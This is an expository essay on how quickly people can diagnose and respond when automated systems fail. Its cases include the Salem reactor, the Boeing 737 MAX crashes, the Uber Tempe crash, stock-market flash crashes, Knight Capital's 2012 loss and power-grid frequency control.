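Control-room operators can respond to a familiar emergency in tens of seconds. On 25 February 1983, a reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed to shut down when its protection system signalled it to, and an operator shut it down by hand about 30 seconds later. Hannaman used 25 seconds as the nominal median for the same emergency. The automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier, but an operator happened to shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment. Because the reactor had stopped anyway, nobody realised that the automatic system had failed until the second incident prompted an investigation.

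Alarms help less when there are too many of them. In July 1994, an explosion occurred at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, about five hours after a lightning storm disrupted the plant. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, one every 2.4 seconds. At that rate, an operator can do little more than silence them. Under EEMUA's guidance on alarm systems, an average of fewer than one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable in normal operation.

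Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) gives typical response targets for on-call software engineers of 5 minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. A service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only 13 minutes in three months, so one five-minute response uses more than a third of that time before anyone starts the repair. The handbook puts the average work on an incident at six hours, including writing it up and fixing the underlying bugs. These figures come from one company and are weak evidence of how long engineers elsewhere take to find a fault.

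### Why supervising slows people down

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more signals the longer they were on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth (1948) reproduced the problem with a clock. Its pointer moved around a blank dial one step a second, but twelve times every half hour it jumped two steps, and volunteers had to press a key when they saw this. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in the remaining hour and a half, even though watching for jumps was their only task.

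Missing one sign of a fault may not matter if another soon follows. If misses are independent, someone who has a 27% chance of missing each sign will miss three in a row only 2% of the time. But misses are not independent when someone has stopped looking, because that person will miss all three.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why people in automated systems usually end up watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the parts that the designers can't work out how to automate. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.

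The supervisor also loses track of what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. They have no time to do this in a sudden failure. A good controller can also hide a developing fault. If a tank leaks, the controller opens the inlet valve further to keep the level steady, and the operator sees a normal reading until the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall. By then, most of the time to harm may have passed.

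In an experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995), people made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. People who had left more of the task to the computer understood their situation less well, and poor understanding was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The most likely explanation was that they had been passively receiving decisions instead of working them out.

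Bainbridge also argued that manual skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be close to a beginner when taking over. Later evidence supports this only in part. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. For these pilots at least, relying on automation seems to have slowed diagnosis more than it slowed their manual control.

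### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

Drivers can put their hands on the wheel before they know what is around them. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers in a simulator to take over either 5 or 7 seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers with the shorter warning reacted sooner but checked their mirrors less and braked more. Judging the warnings by takeover time alone would therefore wrongly favor the shorter one.

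Zhenji Lu and colleagues (2017) measured understanding more directly. They showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and estimate their speeds. Accuracy about the cars' positions stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, while speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. The average takeover of 2.72 seconds is therefore over well before most drivers could describe the traffic they are steering into. Many emergencies don't require such a full picture, since a driver can brake for an obstacle without knowing how fast the car two lanes over is going, but changing lanes to avoid it requires knowing more about the surrounding traffic.

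*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) also concludes, based on later research, that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots touched the controls within seconds but needed minutes to understand the problem. The aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time. It worked by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, which pilots could also move with the trim switches on the control wheel. Using the switches interrupted MCAS, but it started again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high.

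Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and counter it at once, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to identify it as a runaway stabilizer, a failure they had trained for, and turn off the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, adds that Boeing followed Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) puts the assumption at four seconds, which fits one second to recognise the problem and three to react. An international panel of aviation authorities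 found no studies to support the FAA's figures.

Boeing had evidence that some pilots would need more than four seconds to respond to a runaway stabilizer. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots dealt with the fault in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

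A typical response time of four seconds was not enough to show that the design was safe. If four seconds was the median and any response over ten seconds was fatal, between 1% and 12% of pilots would respond too late, based on the lognormal formula and the spreads EPRI measured in nuclear crews. The true figure could be quite different, since airline pilots are not reactor operators and the test took place in a tightening turn, where the deadline was probably shorter than in a normal climb.

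In the simulator tests, Boeing's engineers also moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating the faulty sensor reading that might set off MCAS, so the tests left out the other warnings a crew would face. In flight, the faulty reading made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how so many alerts would affect the pilots' response.

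A Lion Air crew faced this combination on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October 2018. The captain responded to the first MCAS activation within two or three seconds. According to KNKT, the crew then took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, while MCAS kept activating. They then used the cutout switches, flew on with manual trim and landed safely.

The crew survived such a long diagnosis because they could hold off the harm without understanding its cause. Each time MCAS pushed the nose down, they trimmed it back up, which reset the time to harm. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a simulator finding that after two activations with no correction, the control column became too heavy to move. Two ten-second activations, five seconds apart, take about 25 seconds, so without trimming, the crew's time to harm would have been far shorter than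 their diagnosis.

The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled back on the control column in less than two seconds, well within the assumed response time. But pulling the column did not stop MCAS, which moved the stabilizer for ten seconds before he used the trim switches. At the second activation he took eight seconds to use them. MCAS activated more than 20 times over the next several minutes, and he repeatedly countered it.

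The crew never identified a runaway stabilizer. The captain asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not perform them and took about four minutes to find the checklist and start reading it. Air traffic controllers had heard about a flight control problem, but the crew had not declared an emergency, and the controllers gave them eight changes of heading. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed too little. The force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

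Better pilots might have saved the aircraft, as the previous crew did. KNKT found that the first officer's training records already showed difficulties with aircraft handling and checklists. The previous crew also had a third pilot in the cockpit, who warned them that the aircraft was diving. But even they took almost four minutes to understand what was wrong, and a safety case that depends on a response within seconds has to work for weaker crews as well.

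### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car's data and cameras gave the NTSB an unusually exact record of how the car and the employee responded.

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
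|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Software classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
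| About 1 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Hits the woman at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. It recognised the danger 4.4 seconds after first detecting her.

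Uber's engineers had programmed the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They counted on the operator to intervene during that second, but the car did not alert her. The alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the crash, which is less time than people need to press a button in a reaction test. The operator had already looked up by then, and the alert could hardly have made a difference.

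The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to start responding. The lower figure counts from when the car came out of a curve and faced the pedestrian on a straight road, and subtracts the time needed to brake. With 2 seconds, a driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react to a surprise would have had about half a second to spare. Even slowing modestly might have saved the pedestrian by giving her time to walk clear. In Volvo's simulations, the car's standard emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during its tests, started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

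This is only partly a case of Mackworth's effect, because his volunteers were trying to watch, while the operator chose to look at something else. But the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the poor monitoring that develops when a system seldom fails. Research it reviewed found that people detect failures less well when they are rare, so a more reliable system can make the person supervising it worse at noticing failures. The operator had ridden this route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber had also removed a second employee from the test cars, and its supervisors rarely reviewed the video of the operators.

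### What training and better alarms can do

About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the car signalled that it was giving up control, and the operator took over within three seconds. An alert when the radar first detected the woman would have come 5.6 seconds before the crash. If the operator had again taken three seconds to respond and the car had needed 2.1 seconds to stop, it would have stopped with half a second to spare. The software could not have given that alert reliably, because it had not yet identified the object as a person or predicted that she would enter the car's path.

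Setting a monitor to alert earlier usually produces more false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a system once a second for an eight-hour shift and raises a false alarm once in every thousand checks. That is about 29 false alarms a shift. If a real emergency happens once in 20 shifts, the operator hears almost 600 false alarms for each real one, and will sensibly start checking each alarm before acting on it, which adds to the response time.

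Alarms can also save time by telling people what is wrong. After the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB recommended cockpit tools that direct pilots to the most important action when many alerts appear at once. A simpler message might have prevented the Lion Air crash by getting the fault fixed before the flight. The 737 MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle sensors disagreed, but the message worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought, because of a software error. KNKT concluded that with the message, the crew of the previous flight would most likely have reported it, and the maintenance procedure would have led engineers to the faulty sensor overnight, when they had hours to find it.

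Practice also shortens response times. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, drivers who had already experienced one takeover were faster at the next. Google's handbook claims that engineers who follow instructions written in advance restore service about three times as fast as those who improvise, but gives no data for this. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice on the job.

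It is less clear how much practice helps when an emergency comes as a surprise. Casner and colleagues (2013) gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as stalls and engine failures in a simulator. The pilots responded quickly and consistently when an emergency came the way it did in routine training, but more slowly, less consistently and sometimes wrongly when the same emergency came unexpectedly. Crews will therefore respond more slowly to unexpected emergencies than their training records from familiar drills suggest. Varying the drills should help, but instructors can include only failures that someone has thought of.

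The second 737 MAX crash shows that a specific warning can help pilots respond much faster. In November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same failure. They discussed the switches after the automatic nose-down system had activated only twice. According to the flight data, they appear to have used the switches soon afterwards, far sooner than the Lion Air crew that had survived the same failure on an earlier flight.

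But the captain had only partly countered the first activation, so the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew turned the switches off, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the nose up. About half a minute before impact, someone appears to have turned the electric trim back on, and two brief inputs moved the stabilizer slightly. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

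## What happens when trading systems fail?

Computers place most orders on American stock exchanges, and their failures can do damage in milliseconds, minutes or most of an hour. Nobody can step in during a price collapse that lasts less than half a second. The broker Knight Capital had far more time in 2012, when its staff saw a problem almost as soon as the market opened. They looked for the cause while the trading continued, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

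### Crashes that last milliseconds

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched American stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for very fast crashes and spikes. They counted a crash when a stock's price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8%, all in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike was the reverse. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 12 per trading day.

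Johnson and colleagues argued that the market starts to behave differently at roughly the speed of human thought. Over longer periods, the sizes of price movements tend to follow a power law, in which movements twice as large are rarer by a fixed factor. Events lasting more than a second fitted a power law well, but the fit broke down as the researchers added shorter events, starting at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They noted that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. They concluded that people can't influence prices on shorter time scales, where the market enters an "all-machine phase".

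They also built a model of why machines on their own would cause more crashes. Each trader picks from a set of strategies based on recent prices. Very fast programs have time to use only a little of the price history, so they have few strategies to choose from, and many end up buying or selling at the same time. With 1,000 traders and 16 strategies, the model's formulas give a typical price swing of 144 to 204 units. With 8,192 strategies, the swing is about 30 units.

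The model shows that crowding could cause ultrafast crashes, but the price data don't identify the traders, so they can't confirm that crowding caused the crashes observed. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000, so each reduction in the cutoff added a lot of data. A small sample can appear to fit a power law because it is too small to reveal a poor fit. Johnson and colleagues report that other statistics changed too, so sample size may not be the whole explanation.

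Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, proposed a more mundane cause, the American rules on where brokers must send orders. They studied 5,140 of these events from four volatile months. The same shares trade on dozens of exchanges and private venues, and the rules protect only the best price on each exchange. Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares. Exchange A has a buyer for 100 shares at $10.00 and a few others at prices down to $9.90. Exchange B has a buyer for 100 shares at $10.00 and another for 5,000 at $9.99. The trader has to sell 100 shares to B's first buyer, but can then use an *intermarket sweep order* to sell the other 900 on A at prices down to $9.90. The price on A falls by 1% in an instant, although B's second buyer would have taken all 900 shares at $9.99.

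About 68% of the events fit this pattern, and another 5% came from exchanges forwarding orders under the same rules. On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. In that crash, 57 of the 58 trades were sweep orders. Golub's explanation predicts upward spikes as well as crashes, because the order-routing rules apply to buyers as well as sellers. Johnson and colleagues had doubted that a rule about crashes could be responsible, because spikes were about as common.

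The sweep orders explain how a large order can move the price so far, but not who placed it. Ordinary investors can't use sweep orders, so Golub and colleagues speculate that the orders came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second.

In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) tested whether these events needed machines reacting to one another. They found 5,529 events among large American stocks in 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60% of them, a single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5%, and in more than 40%, a single order was enough to meet the 0.8% threshold. A person could have placed such an order. Goldman Sachs had 124 events in 2008 and Apple only nine, which Braun and colleagues attribute to Apple having buyers and sellers at almost every price. Their data recorded times only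 to the nearest second, so they had a limited view of what happened within an event.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the exercise with finer data on 100 heavily traded stocks in each of two later years. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, but 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines stock on a single day, during a wave of speculative buying. Most events happened just after the main trading session opened or closed, when there are fewer standing orders to buy and sell. The largest price jumps tended to follow small volumes of trading, which also suggests a shortage of orders. The patterns were similar to those of 2007 and 2008, although machines did much more of the trading in the later years.

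Thin markets therefore look like a better explanation for most of these events than a switch to an all-machine phase, though Henrichs and colleagues lacked the full record of orders and don't rule out other causes. The explanation matters for the remedy, because regulators can rewrite a routing rule more easily than they can make trading programs more diverse. Whichever explanation is right, the average event that Golub and colleagues studied lasted 413 milliseconds, which is too short for anyone to interrupt, even if a person started it.

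### Is a half-second crash a harm?

Many of these prices don't fully recover after they fall. Braun and colleagues followed the 100 trades after each event. In about a quarter of the events, the price had almost recovered after one trade, but it recovered completely in fewer than 40%, and in about 30% it regained less than a fifth of its fall. If a price recovers before anyone sees it fall, perhaps no one needed to intervene.

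Someone whose sell order went through at the bottom keeps the loss even if the price fully recovers. In an average event, 14,352 shares changed hands while the price moved 2.45%. If a $50 stock fell evenly by that much, the sellers would together get about $9,000 less than at the starting price. The buyers would gain the same amount if the price recovered, so most of this is a transfer between traders.

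Other traders can also pay slightly more for a short time. The gap between the best buying and selling prices averaged 0.24% in the minute before an event and 0.58% in the minute after. Someone selling $10,000 of shares gives up half the gap, so the cost would rise from $12 to $29. The events may not have caused all of this increase, since Henrichs and colleagues found that the gap was already widening before events in 2014 and 2021.

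These losses are small, and traders have largely got used to them. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (2017) reports that about a dozen events a day were still occurring and that many market participants had stopped tracking them. Johnson and colleagues found that the ten stocks with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, and suggested that the events might be like the tiny cracks that precede a structural failure. A simpler explanation is that the 2008 financial crisis frightened buyers away from bank shares, which would cause both the small crashes and the large one.

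A very fast crash can occasionally do lasting damage. On 23 March 2012, the stock exchange operator BATS sold its own shares to the public on its own exchange. Trading opened at $15.25, and within 1.5 seconds a series of sweep orders on a rival exchange drove the price down to $0.0002. BATS withdrew the shares later that day.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known fast crash hit the whole American stock market and took minutes. Staff of two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

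Prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greek debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. Standing orders to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The program sold them in 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, partly by hand.

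The company had set the program's sales target at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb. If two firms pass 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times in a minute, volume rises by 10,000 and the program's sales target rises by 900, although no new buyer has appeared.

High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, but they rarely hold more than a few thousand, and they began selling them at 2:41. The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and ended up holding only about 200 more. Standing orders to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

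At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. By 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the plunge.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined the trades of every account in the E-Mini that day and the three days before. High-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. They and the slower firms whose business is buying from sellers and reselling never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, far fewer than the 75,000 that the mutual fund company wanted to sell. The market could crash without any malfunction, because the machines kept to their usual limits.

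Researchers still disagree about how much the selling program was to blame. The data firm Nanex argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, but Kirilenko and colleagues report that later work found about half its orders took whatever price was available. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause. It sold the remaining 40,000 in roughly the six minutes after the pause, more than twice as fast, but the price rose because buyers had returned, so its selling was enough to push the price down only while they were missing.

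### How much did the five-second pause help?

The exchange's safeguard is designed to detect a potential chain reaction of sales. Many investors place *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. If the waiting stop orders would move the E-Mini by more than 6 index points, about 0.6% at the time, the exchange halts trading. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, and an auction then sets a new starting price.

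Five seconds is too short for a person to find out why a market is collapsing. Someone who already thinks the price is too low may have time to place an order, and a program certainly does. The safeguard also didn't depend on knowing the cause, because it responded to the size of the coming price movement.

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said that the pause let participants supply badly needed orders and ultimately led to the rally. CME has an interest in saying so, but the timing partly supports its claim. The price had fallen 1.7% in the 15 seconds before the halt and stopped falling straight after it. According to the staff report, selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five-second pause.

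The pause probably ended the E-Mini's plunge sooner, but one case is not enough to tell how much sooner. The E-Mini had already fallen more than 5% in under five minutes, and bargain hunters might have arrived even without the pause.

The crash in individual stocks continued to get worse. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their trading programs to pause automatically after a sudden price change, so that staff had time to assess it. At about 2:45 these pauses stopped many of the programs at once. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, how much money they had lost, and whether their systems could cope. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Many firms stayed out of the market completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but could follow only some of their stocks because volume had risen almost tenfold.

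Sell orders kept arriving when hardly any buyers were left. Some trades went through at *stub quotes*, absurd prices that firms post only because a rule requires them to always quote a price. Shares in some well-known companies sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. By about 3:00, most prices were normal again because enough firms had checked their data and resumed trading. People therefore took about 15 minutes to respond effectively, which is fast for a diagnosis involving hundreds of firms but much slower than the crash.

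The exchange's pause in E-Mini trading seems to have brought buyers back, while pauses by individual firms drove them away. One likely reason is that the exchange paused everyone together and reopened with an auction. Firms that paused on their own each had to decide when to return, and none wanted to be the only buyer in a collapsing market.

People could still undo some of the harm afterwards. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98% of the shares traded at prices within 10% of their 2:40 level, but over 20,000 trades, many of them for small investors, were at prices at least 60% away from it. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel all of those trades. They did not cancel less extreme ones, such as a sale at 55% below the 2:40 price.

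The prospect that trades will be cancelled later can also make buyers slower to step in and limit the harm during a crash. A firm that buys shares from a panicked seller and immediately resells them can lose money if the exchange later cancels only one of the trades. Firms cited this as one of their worries when deciding whether to return to the market during the crash. The SEC soon introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks.

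### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost control of the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. The SEC described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a case Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The program took large customer orders and split them into smaller ones. Years earlier it had included a function called Power Peg, which kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders if it ran, even once the customer's order was complete.

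In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. The code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring a check.

The first warning came at 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, when an internal system began sending a group of employees e-mails that named the order program and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't review them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them. When the first e-mail arrived, the time to harm was at least 89 minutes, and the repair was to copy a file to one server.

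When the market opened, the eighth server received customer orders with the switch turned on and began sending small orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't relay this to the server. The program made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it had sold without owning.

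| | Total | Average rate over 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | 4 million | About 1,500 a second |
| Shares | 397 million | About 147,000 a second |
| Unwanted positions, bought and sold | $6.65 billion | About $2.5 million a second |
| Eventual loss | Over $460 million | About $10 million a minute |

The real rates could have varied widely from minute to minute. The loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares, so stopping one minute earlier wouldn't have saved exactly $10 million.

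The attempted repair is another reason for caution about the averages. Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The new code was the obvious suspect, but removing it left the old Power Peg code active on all eight servers. The SEC doesn't say when they did this. If it was halfway through the incident, and the number of trades rose in proportion to the number of faulty servers, almost 90% of the trades would have come after the attempted repair.

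### Time to disconnect, but not to diagnose

Knight detected the problem quickly. When the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an internal account that held unexplained trades. But the account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from.

Knight's main monitoring tool made this harder. It raised no alarms, so it relied entirely on people watching it. It didn't show the limits on each account, so viewers had to memorize them. On busy days, its figures lagged behind the trading and became inaccurate.

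Staff could have disconnected the program from the exchanges without this information. If Knight could have survived a loss of $100 million, its time to harm at the average rate of loss was about ten minutes. If staff had needed five minutes to see the positions, agree that something was wrong and disconnect the program, the time margin would have been plus five minutes, and Knight would have lost about $50 million. The trading actually ran for 45 minutes, so the margin was minus 35 minutes.

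Disconnecting also has drawbacks. Knight would have left customers' orders unfilled, perhaps because of a harmless reporting error, and someone would have had to take responsibility for that. Knight would also still have owned the unwanted shares, so its loss could have kept growing after the trading stopped. But these drawbacks were small compared with losing $10 million a minute. Without a written procedure for such an incident, Knight's technicians tried to repair the system instead of disconnecting it. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

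Knight's trades also hurt some other investors. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some investors got worse prices and others got better ones.

### The market access rule

The SEC already had a rule intended to prevent this. It adopted the *market access rule* in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule requires a broker to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if the order is clearly wrong, duplicates another, or would take the firm or a customer over a preset financial limit. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

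A preset limit can stop a failing system before anyone understands the failure. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At the average rate, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the program after about 40 seconds, at a cost of roughly $7 million. A limit that low might halt legitimate trading on a busy morning, which is presumably why firms hesitate to set one.

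Knight had built such a control for one of its trading groups, whose strategies shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. The order program had a price limit, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including these 212.

Knight's managers nevertheless believed that the firm complied with the rule. In their first review, they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order program itself failed. In October 2011 another part of the firm had lost almost $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. Knight fixed that fault but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. In March 2012 its chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, but the SEC found that this was not what the rule required. The rule was sound, but Knight mostly failed to put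 it into practice in the year before the accident.

### Could AI make financial crises faster?

AI can't do much to shorten a crash that already takes milliseconds. By 2012 the Singapore exchange was advertising an average response time of under 90 microseconds, about 2,500 times faster than a person pressing a button in a reaction test. AI could have more effect on decisions people still make slowly, such as whether and how quickly to sell a large holding.

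On 6 May 2010, one company strained the market by selling in 20 minutes instead of five hours. If AI systems at many investment firms read the same news and decided to sell within seconds, orders that would once have been spread over a day could arrive together. The firms that buy from sellers and resell would have no more money than usual to absorb them.

Johnson's model probably doesn't explain most of the half-second crashes, but it is more relevant to firms that rely on the same few AI models. In Johnson's model, large price swings occur when many traders share a few strategies. Firms using the same AI models might end up sharing strategies too, which could cause large swings over hours as well as milliseconds. So far, this argument rests on the model alone, and no crash has confirmed it.

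Failures may also become harder to diagnose. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* argues that interactions between algorithms make markets more opaque, and gives the example of a brief crash in US government bonds on 15 October 2014. Official investigators had records of what individual participants did, but found no single clear cause. Traders cannot diagnose such an event while prices are moving, so a safeguard that waits for their diagnosis will come too late.

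AI could also speed up the recovery. Much of the delay after 2:45 on 6 May came from staff checking whether prices were real and whether their systems were working. Software that did these checks in seconds would let buyers return sooner. But firms will probably trust AI to sell quickly before they trust it to buy, because a firm that buys into a collapse on bad data can lose a great deal, while selling too early may only mean missing a small gain.

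## What happens when power grids fail?

A power grid can't pause for five seconds the way an exchange can pause trading, because it stores very little electricity and power stations have to produce as much as customers use at every moment. If a large station fails, the shortage can black out a whole region within seconds. Grid engineers therefore automate the first response and leave people the work that takes minutes or hours.

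### Why the frequency falls

In Europe and Australia, the current in the grid alternates at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). Traditional power stations produce it with heavy turbines and generators that all spin in step. If one station fails, customers keep drawing the same power, and the missing energy comes from the rotation of the remaining machines, which slows them down and lowers the frequency.

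This resistance to slowing down is called *inertia*. ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018), from the main Texas grid operator, defines the inertia constant H as the energy stored in a machine's rotation at normal speed, divided by its rated power. A machine with an H of 4 seconds stores as much energy as it produces in 4 seconds at full output.

Let S be the total capacity of the running machines, f₀ the normal frequency and ΔP the missing power. The energy of a spinning object grows with the square of its speed, so at frequency f the machines store H·S·(f/f₀)². The shortage drains ΔP from this store every second. Close to the normal frequency, that gives

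rate of fall = f₀·ΔP / (2·H·S)

Suppose a 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds loses 10% of its capacity. The frequency falls by 50 × 0.1 / (2 × 4) = 0.625 Hz a second, so a fall of 1 Hz takes 1.6 seconds. If H is 2 seconds, the rate doubles to 1.25 Hz a second and the same fall takes 0.8 seconds. A fall of 1 Hz uses only about 4% of the stored energy, but the grid can't use much more, because generators disconnect to avoid damage when they turn too slowly.

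Solar panels and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics and add little inertia unless they are designed to, so the frequency tends to fall faster as they replace older power stations. *Project Inertia Phase II* (2023), a study by the association of European transmission operators, ENTSO-E, examines what would happen if the European grid split into pieces. It treats a piece as at risk of a total blackout if its frequency initially changes by more than 1 Hz a second, or later leaves the range from 47.5 to 51.5 Hz. By the formula, a grid with an H of 4 seconds reaches the first limit when it loses 16% of its capacity, and a grid with an H of 2 seconds reaches it when it loses 8%.

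### Layers of control

Inertia slows the fall but can't stop it, because it adds no new power. Other sources have to replace the missing generation, and each needs some time to do so. Continental Europe uses these layers:

| Layer | What acts | Time to full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Spinning machines | Immediate |
| Frequency containment reserve | Automatic controls at power stations and batteries | 30 seconds |
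| Automatic restoration reserve | A central control computer | 5 minutes |
| Manual restoration reserve | Operators, who call up more generation | 12.5 minutes |

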